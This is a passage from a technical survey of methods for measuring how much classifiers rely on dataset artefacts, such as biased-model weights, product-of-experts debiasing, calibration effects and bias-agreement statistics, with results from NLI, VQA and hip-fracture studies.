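| A: cue and feature | 90% | 50% | 80% / 80% | 0 | −1 |
| B: cue only | 90% | 50% | 50% / 50% | 0 | −1 |
| C: feature only | 80% | 80% | 10% / 50% | +1 | 0 |
| D: feature and half the cue | 80% | 80% | 80% / 80% | +0.5 | −0.5 |

In this ideal case, shuffling the cue lowers *w* by exactly 1 for every model, and the ordinary data are enough to measure reliance, which is 1 − *w*. If there is also a shifted test set, the size of the drop is a useful check. If the biased model is overconfident, for example with log-odds twice as large as they should be, the drop is 0.5 instead of 1, and the weights have to be rescaled to match.

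The biased model's weight is easy to overinterpret. A weight of 0 on ordinary data means that the biased model adds no useful information to the standard model's predictions. This is expected if the standard model already uses the artefact, but the weight would also be near 0 if the biased model were useless, or if the standard model's legitimate evidence happened to contain the same information. A weight of +1 suggests that the standard model ignores the artefact, but if the biased model is contaminated, a positive weight may come from what it has learned about the task.

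A negative weight on ordinary data can mean that the standard model relies on the artefact more than even the training data justify, or that it is overconfident about everything. If B's log-odds were all doubled, its *w* would be −1 on ordinary data (with *v* fixed at 1). It is therefore best to calibrate the standard model before fitting *w*, so that its stated probabilities match how often it is right.

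On shuffled data, a value of −1 means that the model gives the artefact full weight even though it predicts nothing there. A value of 0 means that this artefact does not affect the model's predictions, though others may.

A few hundred examples are enough to distinguish full reliance from no reliance, but not to measure slight reliance. For model A, with both weights fitted, the standard error of *w* is about 0.08 with 1,000 ordinary examples and 0.27 with 100.

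One of Clark and colleagues' training methods also applies a weight to the biased model's log-probabilities. This weight varies from example to example, and they force it to be positive so that the ensemble cannot reverse the bias. An auditor has to allow negative weights, because reliance on the artefact produces a negative weight on shuffled data.

### Similar tests in other fields

The method most similar to this test comes from research on what language models represent internally. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's internal representation. They used to compare the probe's score with that of a probe trained on a baseline, such as the word without its context. This comparison is unfair to a representation that contains only what the baseline lacks, because such a representation would score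 badly on its own. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) instead train one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the representation together, and take the difference between their scores.

Using conditional probing instead of the older comparison can affect the conclusion. In ELMo, an early language model, the older comparison found 0.20 bits of information about part of speech beyond the baseline in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing found 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information that the words themselves already supplied.

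The same idea can be applied to a pair of classifiers in both directions. In the worked example, adding the biased model to C reduces the uncertainty about the label by 0.36 bits per example, while adding it to A or B doesn't reduce it at all. The fitted weight measures whether the biased model adds information in this direction. In the other direction, adding A to the biased model reduces the uncertainty by 0.10 bits, while adding B doesn't reduce it. This distinguishes A from B on ordinary data, where both have an accuracy of 90% and a weight of 0. Because both inputs are final predictions, any information they contain has reached the output, which may not be true of traces found inside a network.

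Economists have a similar notion called forecast encompassing. One forecast encompasses another if combining the two is no more accurate than using the first alone. On ordinary data, A and B encompass the biased model and C does not. *Combining qualitative forecasts using logit* (1998) proposed logistic regression as a convenient way to combine probability forecasts. Clements and Harvey, in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, developed formal tests of encompassing for probability forecasts and studied how the tests behave when the forecasts come from models with estimated parameters, as the predictions of trained classifiers do.

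Clements and Harvey (2011) later showed in *Combining probability forecasts* that the answer may depend on how the forecasts are combined. An auditor should therefore report whether the test added log-odds or averaged probabilities. None of this work deals with dataset artefacts, so it is still unclear how well the fitted weight would perform on real classifiers.

### Dividing by tiny probabilities

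Subtracting log-probabilities is equivalent to dividing one probability by another, which can give absurd results when both are tiny. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Contrastive Decoding*, which uses a small language model to improve the text of a large one. Their method chooses each next token (a word or piece of a word) by subtracting the small model's log-probability from the large model's, in order to avoid faults that are more common in small models, such as repetition.

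In one of the paper's examples, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small one gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are practically zero, but their ratio is more than 37,000, so the token got the highest score of all. The opposite error occurs with easy choices. After "unic", both models gave the ending of "unicorn" a probability of nearly 0.99, so its score was close to zero, below that of bad continuations.

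Li and colleagues solved both problems with a cut-off. They apply the subtraction only to tokens that are at least a tenth as probable under the large model as its most likely token. This excludes "NetMessage" and leaves the right ending as the only candidate after "unic". *LoopCD* (2026) still uses such a cut-off when it subtracts the predictions of an earlier pass in a language model that runs the same layers repeatedly.

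Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing*, warn of the same instability with a two-class example, but their result is the wrong way round. They divide a combined prediction of 10⁻⁸ for the first class by a biased prediction of 10⁻⁶, and report a probability of 0.99 for that class. The ratios are 0.01 for the first class and almost exactly 1 for the second, so the probabilities should be about 0.01 and 0.99. Swapping the two predictions gives the published result.

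When both models are almost certain of the second class, tiny differences in the first class's probability can decide the combined prediction. If one model gives the first class a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a hundred million, swapping the models moves its combined probability from 1% to 99%. No test set of ordinary size can show which of the two tiny probabilities is right. For a classifier with few classes, the simplest precaution is to limit both models' probabilities to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 before taking logarithms.

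*LoopCD* also compares its main method with a control that subtracts the predictions of a deliberately noisy version of the model, to check whether subtracting anything at all would help. An auditor could run a similar control by shuffling the biased model's predictions among the examples and refitting the weight, which should then be close to zero.

### Subtracting the question in visual question answering

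In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) tried subtraction on answering questions about images, a task where the artefact is strong. In an early dataset for this task, "tennis" is the right answer to about 40% of questions about sport, and "yes" is the right answer to almost 90% of questions beginning "Do you see a".

Their network has three branches, which score the possible answers from the question alone, from the image alone and from both together. In the more accurate of their two main versions, the network adds the three scores and applies a log-sigmoid, a function that leaves very negative numbers almost unchanged and flattens large positive ones towards zero. At test time it computes this total twice, first using all three branches. For the second total, it replaces the scores of the two branches that use the image with a constant that is the same for every answer,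 so only the question affects how the answers rank. The network then subtracts the second total from the first and picks the answer with the largest result.

Earlier methods left out the question-only branch at test time. Niu and colleagues object that a question also provides legitimate context. For example, "What color are the bananas?" should narrow the answers to colours without making yellow the default. If the network only added the scores, subtracting the question's part would be the same as leaving out its branch. The log-sigmoid prevents the question's score from cancelling exactly, so some of the context can remain.

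They tested the method on VQA-CP v2, the shifted test set mentioned earlier in which "skiing" replaces "tennis" as the usual answer. One of their base networks scored 37.09% without correction. Training it with the extra branches, but testing only the branch that takes both image and question, raised the score to 48.27%. Subtraction raised it further to 55.05%, so about 7 of the 18 points gained came from subtraction and the rest from training. With two other base networks, subtraction added about 6 points.

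The gain from subtraction was largest on yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 74.60% to 90.61%. But on held-out questions with the same mix of answers as the training data, the corrected network's yes/no accuracy was only 66.24%. If it had just stopped relying on the question, it should have done about equally well on both sets. More likely, the correction went too far, as with model C, and pushed the network towards whichever answer was less common in training. This error raises the score on a test set where the common answers have changed.

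Niu and colleagues argue instead that the method does not over-correct, because its score fell only from 63.10% to 60.94% on VQA v2, a dataset balanced to make guessing from the question harder. This suggests that the method does little harm to overall accuracy, but it does not explain the 24-point gap on yes/no questions.

The method is sensitive to the constant that replaces the missing evidence. When Niu and colleagues let the network learn a separate constant for each answer, it scored 27.52% on the shifted test set, well below the uncorrected network. Constants based on how common each answer was in training gave a score of 38.06%. Because the three branches train together, the question-only branch also influences what the others learn. The experiment therefore shows that subtraction can correct predictions, but not how much an ordinary network relies on the question.

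### Hip fractures and hospital records

The clearest medical example uses separately trained models. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They also had records of patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and whether the patient had recently fallen) and hospital variables, including the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

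A classifier using only the image predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.78, while one using only the hospital variables, which do not describe the bones, reached 0.89. The image also contained information about these variables, since other classifiers could use it to identify the scanner model perfectly and to predict the priority of the order with an AUC of 0.79.

Adding the image to the hospital variables did not improve the prediction, so the image classifier looks like model B in the worked example, which adds nothing to a model built from the artefact. The comparison is less clear when patient variables are included, because adding the image then raised the AUC from 0.87 to as much as 0.91. However, 0.87 is lower than the 0.89 from the hospital variables alone, so these figures probably come from different kinds of model.

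Badgeley and colleagues combined the sources in two ways. Their naive Bayes method assumes that the image prediction and the records are independent given the diagnosis, so it is a product of experts that includes the class prior. Their joint model takes the image features and the records together and can learn how they overlap. Naive Bayes scored 0.84 and the joint model 0.86 with patient variables, rising to 0.90 and 0.91 when hospital variables were added. The differences between the two methods are small but statistically significant.

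Naive Bayes does worse because it counts the overlapping evidence twice. Adding the biased model's log-odds to those of model A has the same problem, because model A has already counted the cue. When the cue and the feature disagree, the combination gives the cue's class a probability of 95%, though it is right only 69% of the time. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so this kind of overconfidence hardly affects it.

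The researchers chose naive Bayes to imitate a doctor who combines an image classifier's score with the patient's history. A doctor who doesn't know that the score already reflects part of that history will be too confident, as naive Bayes is. Relying on the artefact can therefore do harm even in the hospital where the model was trained and the artefact still predicts the label.

To test reliance directly, they built test sets in which the records no longer predicted fractures. They paired each X-ray that showed a fracture with one that didn't, taken from a patient with similar records. This matching has much the same effect as shuffling the cue. The image classifier scored 0.77 when they picked the comparison images at random and 0.76 when they matched age and sex. Matching all the patient variables lowered the score to 0.67. Matching the hospital variables too lowered it to 0.52 (95% confidence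 interval 0.46 to 0.58), so the classifier did no better than chance. If they had matched only age and sex, as some studies do, they would have found almost no reliance.

The classifier may have relied so heavily on these variables because it was weak. Its training set had only 572 images with fractures, and each X-ray was shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels and then summarised in ten numbers. A stronger network from Adelaide, which processed high-resolution images of the hip joint, scored 0.99 both before and after matching, although fewer variables were available to match. Not all of the reliance was on artefacts, since age and a recent fall are legitimate reasons to suspect a fracture.

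### Why averaging ordinary models does not reveal reliance

Combining several standard models does not give the same information. They all learned from the same data, so nobody knows in advance which evidence each one uses. Their average still depends on an artefact if they all rely on the same one, and it can look more robust than any single model if they rely on different ones.

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) measured reliance on backgrounds using handwritten digits placed on photographs. In training, each digit had its own set of backgrounds, so the digit could be identified from the background alone. For testing, he reassigned the sets among the digits and counted how often a prediction matched the digit paired with that background in training.

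With eight backgrounds per digit, a single small network followed the background 26.9% of the time. Averaging eight such networks lowered this to 16.3% and raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%. The accuracy and follow rate of the eight networks add up to more than 100%, so some digits must have kept their own backgrounds after the reassignment, and part of the 16.3% must be correct answers.

As Hidayat points out, the lower follow rate does not show that any single network relied less on the background. The networks may have relied on it as much as before but made different mistakes, which cancelled out in the average. The benefit of averaging also depended on the setup. Switching the loss function to cross-entropy reduced the largest accuracy gain from 17.1 points to 5.3. With very few backgrounds per digit, the follow rate was close to 100% and averaging did not help, because all the networks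 had learned the same artefact.

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) explains how such mistakes can cancel. In its example, two models distinguish dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other also uses the fur. In the training data, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. Given a brown dog on grass, the first model produces scores of 0.4 for dog, 0.6 for cow and 0 for camel, and the second produces 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Both models are wrong, but averaging their scores gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which correctly favours dog. Each model still depends on its artefact as much as before.

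In experiments with real image models, there were many cases where two models were both wrong but a combination of them was right. These combinations averaged the models' internal parameters, not their predictions. In the accompanying theoretical analysis, the more artefacts the combined models use between them, the less each artefact contributes to the result. The effect weakens if one model is much more confident than the other, because its artefacts then dominate the average.

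## Training a second model together with the biased one

A weight fitted to two finished models shows how much of the biased model's evidence the standard model already uses, but not how well the standard model would have done if it had never learned the artefact. To estimate that, one can train another model of the same kind with little reason to learn the artefact, and compare it with the standard model on a shifted test set. The 2019 method of Clark and colleagues trains a model in this way.

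### The procedure

The method has four steps:

1. Train the biased model on the training data and freeze it, so that its parameters no longer change.
2. Run each training example through the biased model and a fresh main model, and combine their class probabilities, *b* and *p*, as a product of experts.
3. Compute the cross-entropy of the combined prediction, and use the gradients to update only the main model.
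4. Discard the biased model and test the main model alone.

For questions about images, Clark and colleagues gave the biased model only the question type, which is one of 65 categories based on the first few words, such as "What color is". If "white" is the usual answer to such questions, the biased model already predicts it, so the main model gains more by learning to recognise the exceptions from the image than by learning the same pattern.

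### Why easy examples teach the main model less

The gradient of the loss shows how this works. For the main model's score for class *k* (the number that the softmax function turns into a probability), it is

gradient = p̂_k − y_k

Here p̂_k is the combined probability of class *k*, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Ordinary training uses the same formula with the main model's own probability in place of p̂_k. So in ensemble training, the size of the update depends on how wrong the combined prediction is, even if the main model's own prediction is very wrong.

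Suppose there are three classes and an untrained main model gives each a probability of one third. In ordinary training, the gradient for the correct class has a size of 0.67. If the biased model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the gradient drops to 0.10. If the biased model gives it 0.05, the gradient rises to 0.95, and if the biased model gives all three classes equal probabilities, the gradient stays at 0.67. As the biased model's probability for the correct class approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero and the main model learns almost nothing from the example.

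The bias-conflicting examples stop the main model from learning the artefact, because their gradients push it away from the cue. Small gradients alone would only slow that learning. In the worked example of the previous section, a cue matches the label 90% of the time. Averaged over the examples, the push towards using the cue is 0.9 minus the combined probability of the cue's class. While the main model ignores the cue, the combined probability is 0.9 and the push is zero. If the main model also gave the cue's class 0.9, the combined probability would be 0.988 and the push would be −0.088, away from the cue. The main model therefore learns to use only the real feature, like model C.

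He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, developed the same method independently. They add the two models' scores before applying softmax, which gives the same combined prediction, and describe the main model as fitting what the biased model leaves unexplained. They also show that the loss splits into two parts, apart from a constant:

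loss = −log p_correct + log Σ_k b_k p_k

The main model's training loss has two parts. The first is the ordinary loss. The second is large when the two models give high probabilities to the same classes, so training pushes the main model to differ from the biased one. This helps only if the biased model has not also learned features that are relevant to the task.

### The gap as an estimate of what reliance cost

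The diagnostic is the ensemble-trained model's accuracy on the shifted test set minus the standard model's. If the two models differ only in whether they learned the artefact, this gap is the accuracy the standard model lost by relying on it.

In the worked example, the ensemble-trained model is right on 80% of the shuffled examples and model A on 50%, a gap of 30 points. Model B, which uses only the cue, has the same gap. Model D has a gap of zero because its labels do not depend on the cue, although its confidence does. The gap therefore measures only the wrong labels that reliance causes.

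Clark and colleagues ran an experiment in which the gap can be checked against a known answer. They added a digit to the start of each hypothesis in MNLI, and in 80% of the training examples the digit indicated the correct label. In the shifted test set the digits were random. They also trained a reference model on data with random digits, which shows how well the same network does when there is no artefact to learn.

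The standard model scored 69.36% on the shifted set and the reference model 78.94%, so reliance on the digit lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. The ensemble-trained model scored 76.27%, which is 6.9 points above the standard model, and this gap was 72% of the true loss. In a variant where the digit usually ruled out one of the labels, the gap was 85% of the loss.

The gap fell short partly because the ensemble-trained model still used the digits. It scored 81.32% when the digits were as informative as in training and 76.27% when they were random, whereas a model that ignored them would have scored about the same on both. The standard model scored 86.49% and 69.36%, respectively.

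The method worked less well in a third variant, where the digit was informative in only 80% of the examples and a marker at the end of the hypothesis showed which ones. The biased model saw the digit but not the marker, so it was always equally confident. The gap captured just 55% of the true cost. Where the marker showed that the digit was random, the main model had learned to cancel the biased model's prediction. Tested alone on these examples, it gave the label indicated by the digit an average probability of 22.5%, whereas an unbiased model would have given it a third.

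### Variants of the method

Clark and colleagues' answer to this problem was to let the main model decide how far to trust the biased one on each example. Their learned-mixin method uses the combination

softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

where g(x) is a positive weight computed from the main model's internal representation of the example. In the experiment with the marker, the weight was practically zero when the digit was random and averaged 1.91 when it was informative. The gap then captured 80% of the true cost.

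The extra freedom creates a different problem, because the main model can set the weight near zero everywhere and learn the artefact as usual. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ × H(softmax(g(x) log b))

*H* is the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally probable, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight near zero makes the biased model's contribution nearly uniform, so the penalty pushes the weight up. In one experiment on finding answers in a passage, the average weight was 0.13 without the penalty and 5.16 with it. Anyone using this version as a measurement should report the average weight, because a gap of zero is uninformative if the biased model had almost no effect on training.

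Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, tested a product of experts and also a simpler loss that doesn't combine the predictions at all. Their debiased focal loss multiplies each example's ordinary loss by a factor that depends on the biased model:

loss = −(1 − b_correct)^γ × log p_correct

(The published formula lacks the minus sign.) With their default of γ = 2, an example keeps 1% of its loss if the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 90% if the probability is 0.05. Setting γ = 1 gives the reweighting that Clark and colleagues used as a baseline. Reweighting needs some examples that the artefact doesn't help with. In the experiment where the digit only ruled out a label, the biased model gave nearly every correct label a probability of about 0.5, so all examples had similar weights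 and reweighting captured only 21% of the true cost.

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, train a question-only branch at the same time as a network for visual question answering. The branch produces a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and training uses the masked scores:

masked scores = f(image, question) × σ(n(question))

Here *f* gives the network's scores, *n* is the question-only branch and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Their example question is about the colour of a banana. If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.8 to 0.94 and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If the banana is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. They remove the question-only branch at test time. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried the mask on language tasks, it made almost no difference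 on SNLI (+0.1 points on hard examples) or on HANS (−0.1).

All these methods need a named artefact, or at least a biased model built in advance. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, instead train a small model and a large one together, on the assumption that the small one will pick up the simple patterns. The combined prediction and the loss are

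p̂ = softmax(log f_large + log f_small + log prior)

loss = CE(p̂) + 0.2 × CE(small model)

CE is the cross-entropy. The second term of the loss also trains the small model to predict the label by itself, so the small model tends to learn the simple patterns. The prior is a separate term so that the product does not count it twice.

To discourage the large model from learning the same patterns as the small one, Clark and colleagues refit a small final classifier on top of each model during training, so that each predicts the label as well as it can alone. If both models contain the same evidence, the product counts it twice and becomes overconfident, and training then removes the evidence from one of them. Training the small model first and then freezing it always worked poorly, sometimes leaving the large model close to chance, because the small model had learned much more than the artefact.

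A gap found this way shows that some easily learned pattern lowered the standard model's accuracy. Because nobody has specified an artefact, the choice of test set is the only clue to which pattern it was.

### Results from 2019 and 2020

The table lists the main results in per cent. MNLI Hard and SNLI Hard contain the test examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. In FEVER Symmetric, each claim appears with each label, so the claim alone does not reveal the label. The scores are accuracies, except that SQuAD uses F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping answers, and TriviaQA uses exact match.

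| Source and method | Training data | Shifted test set | Standard | Ensemble-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues 2019, learned-mixin with penalty | VQA-CP v2 | Answer frequencies changed | 39.18 | 52.05 |
| Same | SQuAD | Misleading sentence added to the passage | 42.54 | 51.84 |
| Same | TriviaQA without questions about places | Questions about places | 41.23 | 47.77 |
| Clark and colleagues 2019, product of experts | MNLI | HANS | 62.40 | 67.92 |
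| Cadene and colleagues, mask | VQA-CP v2 | Answer frequencies changed | 38.46 | 47.11 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, product of experts | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric | 56.49 | 66.25 |
| Same | SNLI | SNLI Hard | 80.53 | 82.15 |
| Same | MNLI | HANS | 61.88 | 66.31 |
| Clark and colleagues 2020, mixed capacity | VQA-CP v2 | Answer frequencies changed | 57.65 | 66.10 |
| Same | MNLI | MNLI Hard | 75.62 | 77.58 |
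| Same | Photographs of animals | Misleading backgrounds | 78.42 | 80.01 |

The largest gain, almost 13 points, is on the visual questions whose answer frequencies differ between training and test. Clark and colleagues describe it as 12 points.

These results are old, and the main model in most of the language rows is BERT-base, which is very small by current standards. They illustrate how the method behaves, but not how much today's models rely on artefacts. Product-of-experts training is still in use, for example in Mathew's 2026 study of NLI.

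Even among these old models, the stronger ones did not always have a small gap, so the gap has to be measured again for each model. On SNLI Hard, it was 4.8 points for InferSent, an older sentence model, and 1.6 for BERT. On the visual questions, the 2020 experiments used a network pretrained on captioned images, which had a standard score 18 points higher than the 2019 network's. It still gained 8.5 points from ensemble training, or 10.8 when the small model was also used at test time to rule out very unlikely answers.

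The mixed-capacity gaps are probably underestimates. Clark and colleagues also trained the same large models with biased models built for the specific artefact. The gap was then larger, rising from 8.5 to 12.7 points on visual questions, from 2.0 to 4.2 on MNLI Hard, and from 1.6 to 9.3 on the animal photographs. The last comparison is somewhat unfair, since they chose the test photographs using a classifier of small image patches. It still suggests that a small general-purpose model can miss most of an artefact.

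### What else can open the gap

The two models may differ in more than their use of the artefact. Each difference below can change the gap, and most are simple to control for.

**Less effective training data.** Examples that the biased model predicts well have little influence, so the main model in effect trains on fewer examples, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge. This loss of data usually lowers the ensemble-trained model's score and makes the gap too small. In an extreme version, He and colleagues deleted every example that a word-overlap model got right. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell from 84.5% to 51.7%, compared with 81.7% when they kept the examples and trained BERT with the biased model.

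Weaker training can also make the gap too large. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) examines methods meant to make networks use the relevant part of an image. It attributes their gains on VQA-CP v2 to regularisation, meaning the networks fitted the training data less closely and so forgot the usual answers. These methods don't use a biased model, but ensemble training could have the same side effect.

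A suitable control is another model trained with the biased model's predictions shuffled among training examples that have the same label. The shuffled predictions are right as often as before and reduce the effective training data by a similar amount, but they no longer follow the artefact. Any gap between this control and the standard model comes from something other than reliance on the artefact.

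Clark and colleagues had no separate shifted data in 2019, so they chose the strength of the entropy penalty on the shifted test set itself, with values from 0.005 to 2.0 across their experiments. On the visual questions, learned-mixin scored 48.69% without the penalty and 52.05% with it, so about 3.4 of the 12.9 points depend on a setting chosen using the test answers. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found a similar effect on HANS, where their focal loss scored 69.26% with the default γ and 71.95% with the best of five values.

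*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) complains more broadly that researchers designed almost all the methods evaluated on VQA-CP specifically to do well on its test set. The remedy is to choose settings on separate shifted data, or fix them in advance, and to tune the standard model just as much. Clark and colleagues (2020) set aside 40,000 of the shifted visual questions for choosing settings and used one setting for all their main experiments.

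He and colleagues trained BERT for four passes over the data in the ordinary way and for eight passes with a biased model, because it learned more slowly that way. They do not report how much results varied between runs, although BERT's score on HANS varies by several points from one random start to another. Both models should get the same amount of training, and the gap between their scores should be averaged over several runs.

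Training with a biased model can reduce reliance on an artefact that the biased model cannot detect. One of He and colleagues' biased models saw only the hypothesis, so it could not detect words shared with the premise. Training with it still raised BERT's F1 score for non-entailment from 7.8 to 79.8 on the HANS pairs that contain the same words in a different order, compared with 70.9 for a biased model built for word overlap. (F1 here combines the share of non-entailed pairs that the model finds with the share of its "non-entailment" answers that are right.) The word-overlap model helped more on the other two parts of HANS.

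He and colleagues say that the hypothesis-only model brought the smaller improvement, but this is true only of those other two parts. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues ran almost the same comparison and got the expected result. BERT trained with a hypothesis-only model scored 60.43% on HANS, slightly below the 61.88% it scored with standard training. The difference may come from the longer training or from chance. In either case, an auditor should also train with a biased model for an unrelated artefact, as a placebo. If this produces a similar gap, the gap does not measure reliance on the artefact in question.

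Ensemble training can over-correct, as Niu and colleagues' subtraction probably did, and over-correction raises scores on a test set that reverses the artefact. Cadene and colleagues' gain came mostly from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.85% to 68.65%. On questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number, accuracy stayed at 43.2%. Better use of the image should have helped with those too, so some of the gain may come from over-correction. Over-correction does not raise scores on a test set in which the artefact is unrelated to the label.

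Rebalancing the training data gives another estimate of the accuracy lost to reliance on artefacts, and it doesn't need a biased model. When Cadene and colleagues sampled questions so that all answers were equally common within each question type, their standard network's score rose from 38.46% to 42.11%, less than half the rise with the mask. Ideally the two estimates would agree, and a difference this large is a reason to doubt both.

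### When the biased model is overconfident

Even with these controls, the gap depends on the biased model's probabilities. The main model learns what must be added to the biased model's log-odds to get the right total, so an error in those log-odds reappears in the main model with the opposite sign.

In the worked example, the cue contributes log-odds of 2.20 and the real feature 1.39. Suppose the biased model is overconfident and gives the cue's class 99%, or log-odds of 4.60. The main model then has to learn −2.40 for the cue to bring the total back to 2.20. This outweighs the real feature, so the main model always predicts the class opposite to the cue's. It is right on 50% of the shuffled examples, the same as the standard model A, so the accuracy gap between them disappears even though A relies heavily on the cue.

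An underconfident biased model causes the opposite problem. If it gives the cue's class only 60%, the main model has to add the missing 1.79 in log-odds, and its label always matches the cue, so the gap is again zero. Smaller errors do no harm here, because the real feature decides the main model's label as long as the biased model's probability for the cue's class is between about 69% and 97%.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, proved two general results of this kind. They assumed two equally common classes, an artefact and legitimate evidence that are independent given the label, and a main model that reaches the best possible solution. They grouped the examples by the probability that the biased model gives them. A group's calibration error is the difference between this probability and how often the class occurs in the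 group.

They prove that, on shifted data, once the calibration error exceeds a threshold, the main model picks the label favoured by the legitimate evidence less often as the error grows. The threshold is lower when the legitimate evidence is weaker. In the example, a legitimate feature contributing less than 1.39 would be outweighed at a smaller calibration error.

By the theorem about ordinary data, the main model departs from the best available prediction exactly when the biased model gives the predicted label a higher probability than the full evidence justifies. When the cue and the feature disagree, the cue's class has a probability of 69% given the full evidence. A calibrated biased model gives it 90%, so the main model switches to the other class. This lowers accuracy on ordinary data from 90% to 80%, an unavoidable loss from ignoring a useful cue. When the cue and the feature agree,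 their class has a probability of 97% given the full evidence. A biased model that gives it 99% makes the main model switch here as well, and accuracy drops to 10%. Making an overconfident biased model less confident can therefore improve the main model on both kinds of data.

Xiong and colleagues found that the biased models in common use were poorly calibrated, and they tried two corrections. Temperature scaling divides all the biased model's scores by one fitted number, which changes its confidence but never its predicted label. Dirichlet calibration fits a more flexible transformation of the log-probabilities and can change the label too. For the word-overlap model on MNLI, the average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 9.83 percentage points to 7.70 with temperature scaling and to 4.47 with Dirichlet calibration. For the claim-only model on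 FEVER, it fell from 7.11 points to 6.23 and 1.73, respectively.

They then trained BERT with each version of the biased model. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the product of experts, averaged over five runs.

| Training | FEVER, ordinary | FEVER Symmetric | MNLI, ordinary | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.1 | 56.5 | 84.2 | 61.2 |
| With the uncorrected biased model | 84.0 | 62.0 | 82.8 | 68.1 |
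| With temperature scaling | 82.0 | 63.3 | 83.9 | 69.1 |
| With Dirichlet calibration | 87.1 | 65.9 | 84.1 | 70.7 |

Both corrections raised the scores on the shifted sets, and on MNLI they also recovered most of the accuracy lost on ordinary data. This fits the theory, since the word-overlap model was overconfident. The hypothesis-only model for MNLI was underconfident, and correcting it slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary data, from 83.2% to 82.7% with Dirichlet calibration, which the theory also predicts. The FEVER scores on ordinary data are harder to interpret because the mix of labels differs between the training and development data.

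The evidence that calibration itself causes the improvement is weaker than it appears from the last row. Dirichlet calibration also made the biased models more accurate, so it changed more than their confidence. Temperature scaling is a better test of calibration alone, and it added only about one point on each shifted set, while individual runs on HANS typically varied by about three points. Calibrating the biased model didn't help learned-mixin on HANS, where the score fell from 65.5% to 62.7% with Dirichlet calibration. Learned-mixin already adjusts the biased model's weight during training, so the theorems don't cover it. Results on image classification were also inconsistent, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to clearer labels and therefore stronger legitimate evidence.

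The choice of correction affects measurement more than these modest gains suggest. On FEVER Symmetric, the gap between the standard and the ensemble-trained model is 5.5 points with the uncorrected biased model and 9.4 points after Dirichlet calibration. The standard model is the same in both cases, so its reliance on artefacts has not changed, but the estimated effect of that reliance on performance is about 70% larger after calibration.

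## Measuring where the two models agree and disagree

Counting identical labels avoids much of this trouble with calibration because it ignores the models' confidence. It also requires no further training. An auditor runs the standard and biased models on the same test set and records their bias agreement, the share of examples on which they predict the same label.

### Why raw agreement misleads

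High bias agreement does not by itself show that a model relies on artefacts, because two models also agree whenever both are right. A perfect model relies on no artefact, yet agrees with the biased model on exactly the examples the biased model gets right. Its bias agreement therefore equals the biased model's accuracy, which would be 67% for a typical hypothesis-only model on SNLI.

The observed agreement has to be compared with what two unrelated models would show. Let *a* and *b* be the two accuracies and *K* the number of classes. Assume that the models' errors are independent and that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong labels. Both models are then right on a share *ab* of the examples. Both are wrong on a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and in one out of *K* − 1 of these cases they pick the same wrong label. This gives

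expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (K − 1)

### A worked case from 2026

Mathew reports the figures needed for this calculation. He trained ELECTRA-small, a language model with 14 million parameters, on SNLI in three ways: on the hypotheses alone, in the ordinary way, and with less weight on examples where the hypothesis-only model was confident. The last two columns of the table come from the formula above.

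| Model | Accuracy | Bias agreement | Expected agreement | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only | 45.80% | – | – | – |
| Standard | 89.30% | 49.85% | 43.80% | 6.05 |
| Reweighted | 89.10% | 45.00% | 43.76% | 1.24 |

Raw agreement fell by about a tenth, while agreement beyond chance fell by about four fifths. Most of the raw agreement comes from examples that both models get right, and this part hardly changed.

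The assumptions behind the expected value are only roughly true. Some SNLI labels are doubtful, and two models may give the same reasonable answer to a mislabelled pair, which raises their agreement without any reliance on an artefact. This affects the standard and reweighted models about equally, so the drop from 6 points to 1 is more trustworthy than either number alone.

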